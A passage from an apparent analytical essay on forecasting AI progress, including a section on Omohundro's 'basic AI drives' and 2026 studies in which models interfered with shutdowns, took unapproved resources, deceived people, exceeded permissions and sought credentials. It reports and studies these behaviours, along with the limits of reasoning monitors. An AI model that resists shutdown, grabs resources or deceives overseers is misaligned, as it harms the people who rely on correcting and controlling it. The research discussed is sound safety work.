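The even spread over factors of ten is much harder to defend. It expresses ignorance, and the answer depends on the upper limit. If the search could take at most 10⁴⁰ operations, the chance by 2030 would be 30% before halving. The assumed growth matters about as much. The chance is 13% if the total grows a hundredfold and 27% if it grows ten-thousandfold.

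It is also unclear whether developers are searching in the relevant sense. Evolution tried countless variations, whereas companies use most of their computing power to train and run a few designs they already know. That would make success less likely than the formula implies. On the other hand, researchers have some idea of why their next attempt might work, which evolution never did. Nobody knows how to weigh these differences against each other. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra also applies here, since what a brain needs may be a poor guide to what a machine needs.

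A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. If computation kept growing a thousandfold every five years, his formula would reach 50% in about 2037, or in about 2050 with the halving. His median lies between the two, so he seems to have treated the formula as one input among several, which is probably the right way to use it.

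Erdil's method has so far better predicted the order in which AI would gain abilities. He expected AI to match people first where it has plenty of data and where evolution had not given people a very efficient algorithm. Scientific reasoning meets both conditions better than vision and movement do. A 2023 study, by contrast, had listed scientific skill as protecting a job from language models. Since Erdil made his forecast, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while robots still can't reliably clear a table. He deserves some credit for this, but not much, because the forecast was only 20 months old by then and AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he made it.

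### The case for planning around known methods

In November 2016, when supervised networks led the field, Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, even if another kind was more likely. By this he meant AI that could match people without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that developers would build it at more than 10%.

His reasons were mostly practical. Researchers already had systems of this type to work on. If powerful AI came soon, there would be less time for a new method to appear, and early safety work would matter most. He guessed that an hour of that work might be ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years. Whatever replaced the known methods would probably reuse many of their techniques, so some of the safety work would still apply.

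He also gave an upper limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the final design. Suppose the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the final one, and safety work is useless if it targets the wrong design. Researchers who concentrate on the most likely design then have a 25% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the final design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. They lose less if some of their work carries over to other designs.

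Some researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, objected that making prosaic AI safe was probably impossible, and that people first had to understand intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if prosaic AI could not be made safe, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build it.

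Ten years later, his choice looks broadly right. The leading systems are still neural networks, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, as he thought most likely. It looks less good in detail, because he pictured systems that learned mainly from rewards, as game-playing programs did. Safety researchers in 2026 mainly work with models that first learned from text and write out their reasoning, and no such models were available to study in 2016.

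People who predicted that a particular new method would replace the current one were almost always wrong. Christiano's argument therefore requires only that current methods are more likely to last than any single rival is to replace them, and that research on them would still have some value if they were replaced.

Google DeepMind plans in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists five assumptions behind the company's safety work. One is that the most advanced systems will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. Another is that ability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow continuously. Progress could still accelerate, because DeepMind also assumes that AI could speed up AI research, and research effort might then grow very fast.

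### What a given height on the graph means

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they accept that a line on a graph that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that people rarely care about the line itself. People want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height, and the graph doesn't show that.

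Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so Gwern's projection from GPT-3 to a much larger model implies that perplexity would fall from about 5.6 to 3.5. Nobody could have worked out from those two numbers how well either model plays chess. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have to run the AI to find out, and that better algorithms may make the graph irrelevant.

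The history of scaling mostly supports them, though forecasters have found partial ways around the problem. OpenAI measured small models' coding scores as well as their loss, so it could extrapolate the scores directly to larger models. METR's time horizon is expressed in hours of human work, which means more to most people than perplexity does. But the same difficulty remains with METR's chart, because a model that completes a week-long software task may still do poor work in an ordinary job.

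Converting a system's scores into an estimate of its abilities has depended on earlier systems for which people could compare the two. A new kind of system has no such predecessors, so somebody would have to measure the relationship again from the beginning. No earlier cases can exist for the outcome that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI able to kill everyone. This is why they decline to say when it will happen and argue instead about what a superintelligent AI would do. They object to dating such events from a graph, but this objection doesn't apply to short-term forecasts that extend trends in measured scores.

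### Omohundro's forecast of how AI would behave

Forecasts of what AI will be like can also be tested, and one of the best known now has some evidence behind it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the argument at a conference in 2008, he said it made no difference whether engineers built a system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, published transcript). He assumed only that the system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it.

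Omohundro's example was a robot whose goal is to win at chess. A better algorithm would help it win every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. A careless change to its goals would ruin every later game, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are and protect them. He expected it to express them as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste effort for no gain. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. The robot would win no games while switched off, and would win more with more computers and energy. Omohundro concluded that it would resist being switched off and try to take resources, regardless of whom it hurt.

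Armstrong and colleagues consider it almost certain that an AI *could* develop these drives, because each step helps it achieve its original goal. The claim that a typical AI *would* develop them needs more assumptions. People could gain from the same steps, yet many turn down powerful careers and few try hard to become more rational. An AI might also decide that turning its values into a single formula is too risky, because it could lose something it cares about but can't describe. If it rarely met anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies, it would have little reason to remove them. Wanting more resources is dangerous only if the AI will sacrifice nearly everything else to get them, which is most plausible if its goal is very simple.

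Later work also supports this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Gallow's argument that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards keeping its desires and its options, but won't necessarily act on that bias.

In 2026 researchers could observe real agents. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on ordinary computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one.

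The circumstances that raised the rate are more informative than the average. The rate rose from 2% to 18% when the official procedure could not work. Telling the models that the job was critically important had no effect. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less often if it didn't help with the job. This is roughly what Omohundro's reasoning implies, since the models sought resources when those resources were useful. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users.

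In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) asked one small open model the same 76 questions at 16 points in its training. An AI judge identified the answers that showed reasoning of the kind Omohundro feared, such as arguments for avoiding shutdown or hiding bad behaviour. The share of such answers was 25% before the model was trained on preferences and then by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It peaked at 46% early in the reinforcement learning and ended at 12%. If rewarding a model for reaching goals steadily produced these drives, the share should have been highest at the end. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak.

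Agents inside AI companies have behaved worse than either experiment might suggest. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish, the task. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they mostly wanted to learn how their test was scored, although some sought shared infrastructure or login credentials.

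Omohundro was therefore right that AI could come to behave like this. Whether it typically would is still open, and hard to settle because he wrote about "sufficiently powerful" systems and a defender can always say that today's are not powerful enough. The agents of 2026 sought access and resources to finish their current task. His chess robot always has another game to win, which gives it a much stronger reason to protect itself. If developers build systems with open-ended goals, his argument will apply to them more directly.

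The forecast has lasted through three paradigm changes, if smaller changes are counted, because it is based on a system having a goal and does not depend on how the system works. That generality also makes it vague. A developer in 2008 could have learned from it what to watch for, but not how often it would happen, in which models, or when.

### Mixing a trend forecast with a wider one

A forecaster can combine both styles. One simple way is to make one forecast that assumes the current paradigm continues and another that assumes a new one arrives, then weight them by the estimated chance of each.

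History gives a rough starting point. If there have been k changes in the 70 years since 1956, and every year is equally likely to bring another, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

w = 1 − e^(−5k/70)

The broad count has two changes, from rules to statistical learning and from statistical learning to deep learning, which gives a 13% chance. The fine count has four, which gives 25%. Also counting expert systems as a new paradigm after the early problem solvers brings the total to five and the chance to 30%.

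Suppose somebody in late 2026 wants to know when AI will reach a certain score. The trend points to about 2030. For the case in which a new paradigm arrives within five years, the forecaster makes a second, wider forecast, because the new method might speed things up, as it did in Go, or might take years to catch up with the old one. If T is the probability from the trend and W the probability from the wider forecast, the mixed forecast is

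(1 − w) × T + w × W

All the probabilities in the two middle columns below are invented for the example.

| Outcome | Trend | Wider forecast | Mixed, w = 13% | Mixed, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by the end of 2027 | 2% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Reached by the end of 2031 | 80% | 50% | 76% | 71% |
| Not reached by the end of 2046 | 1% | 15% | 3% | 5% |

The middle row hardly depends on which count the forecaster uses. The first and last rows change proportionally much more, since even the smaller weight roughly doubles or triples the chance of an extreme result. If the score is reached in 2027, the logarithmic penalty is 5.6 bits for the trend alone and 4.1 bits for the mixture with the 30% weight. If it isn't, the mixture's penalty is higher by less than a tenth of a bit. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% to an olympiad gold medal would have benefited from some of this caution.

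When AI lacks an ability entirely, forecasters have no trend from which to estimate T. They can instead use an estimate that starts from the brain, like Erdil's, with a correspondingly wide range.

The weight is much less certain than the formula suggests. Even if the rate were constant, the 95% interval for the chance of a change within five years would run from about 2% to 40% given two changes in 70 years, and from about 11% to 57% given five.

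The rate probably isn't constant, either. On the fine count, three of the four changes came in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026. At that pace, the chance of another within five years is about 66%. The pace may have picked up because far more people and money went into AI, and AI systems that do research could raise it further. But people also divide recent history more finely than old history, and by 2050 the move from pretrained models to reasoning models may seem too minor to count. Investment could also slow the pace, because companies have spent heavily on chips and software that suit neural networks and will switch only to a much better method.

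The formula also leaves out the case where the current method stalls and nothing replaces it for a long time, as happened with language after expert systems. That case falls within the 70% or 87% chance that no new paradigm arrives, where the mixture uses only the trend. A careful forecaster would add a third forecast for it, or at least lower the trend's 80%.

### Evidence that should carry over to a new kind of system

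Of the evidence available in 2026, trends in resources are the most likely to hold after a change of method. Computing power kept getting cheaper through the eras of rules, statistics and neural networks, and the cost of a chip doesn't depend on which program runs on it. Any method that learns from examples or searches through possibilities will probably benefit. But today's AI chips are good at the particular arithmetic that neural networks need, and a different method might get less out of them. Some of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency also come from techniques that help only the current type of model. A forecaster who expects a new paradigm therefore has more reason to rely on the trend in hardware prices than on the trend in algorithms.

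The difficulty of a task seems to carry over fairly well from one method to the next. Using hands in a cluttered room was too hard for hand-written rules and supervised networks, and it is still hard for systems built on language models. This may be because the skill took so long to evolve, but Brooks applied the same argument to language and was wrong. Language came sooner because people had already written so much down. A task's difficulty therefore depends partly on the data available, and robots might improve much faster than their history suggests if a method could learn movement from ordinary video.

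Error patterns are less dependable, although Steinhardt has argued that findings about neural networks generalise surprisingly far. In 2013 researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead, could make a network misclassify it. Networks later trained in new ways had the same weakness and the same main partial remedy. Steinhardt compares this with biologists learning things that hold for people by studying viruses that infect bacteria, though he admits that all living things share ancestors, which AI systems might not. One reader extended the comparison by imagining aliens who study only bacteria and wrongly conclude that the intelligent species on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

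Steinhardt's evidence is less useful the more a new system differs from today's. All his examples are deep learning, so they support applying findings from one kind of deep learning system to another, but not to systems built on a different method. Expert systems, for example, failed outside their narrow fields but did not invent fluent false facts, one of the best-known faults of language models. Findings don't always carry over even within deep learning. LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate over a long answer described early language models fairly well but reasoning models badly.

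Safety test results probably transfer least. In the study by Alparslan and colleagues, the same model gave nearly four times as many worrying answers early in its reinforcement learning as at the end, so a result from one stage of training was a poor guide to a later stage, let alone to another kind of system. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured rates from 0% to 17% among models of the same general type. Their finding about blocked procedures may hold for longer than those rates, because any system that pursues a goal can gain from a shortcut in that situation. Christiano would also expect some safety techniques to carry over along with the training techniques they were designed for.

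Safety results about monitoring, for example, depend on the method. METR judged in June 2026 that reading models' reasoning was likely to reveal harmful plans, because the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. A system like LeCun's would plan with lists of numbers, which nobody could read directly. Language models have also become better at tasks without written reasoning, so this safeguard could weaken even without a new paradigm.
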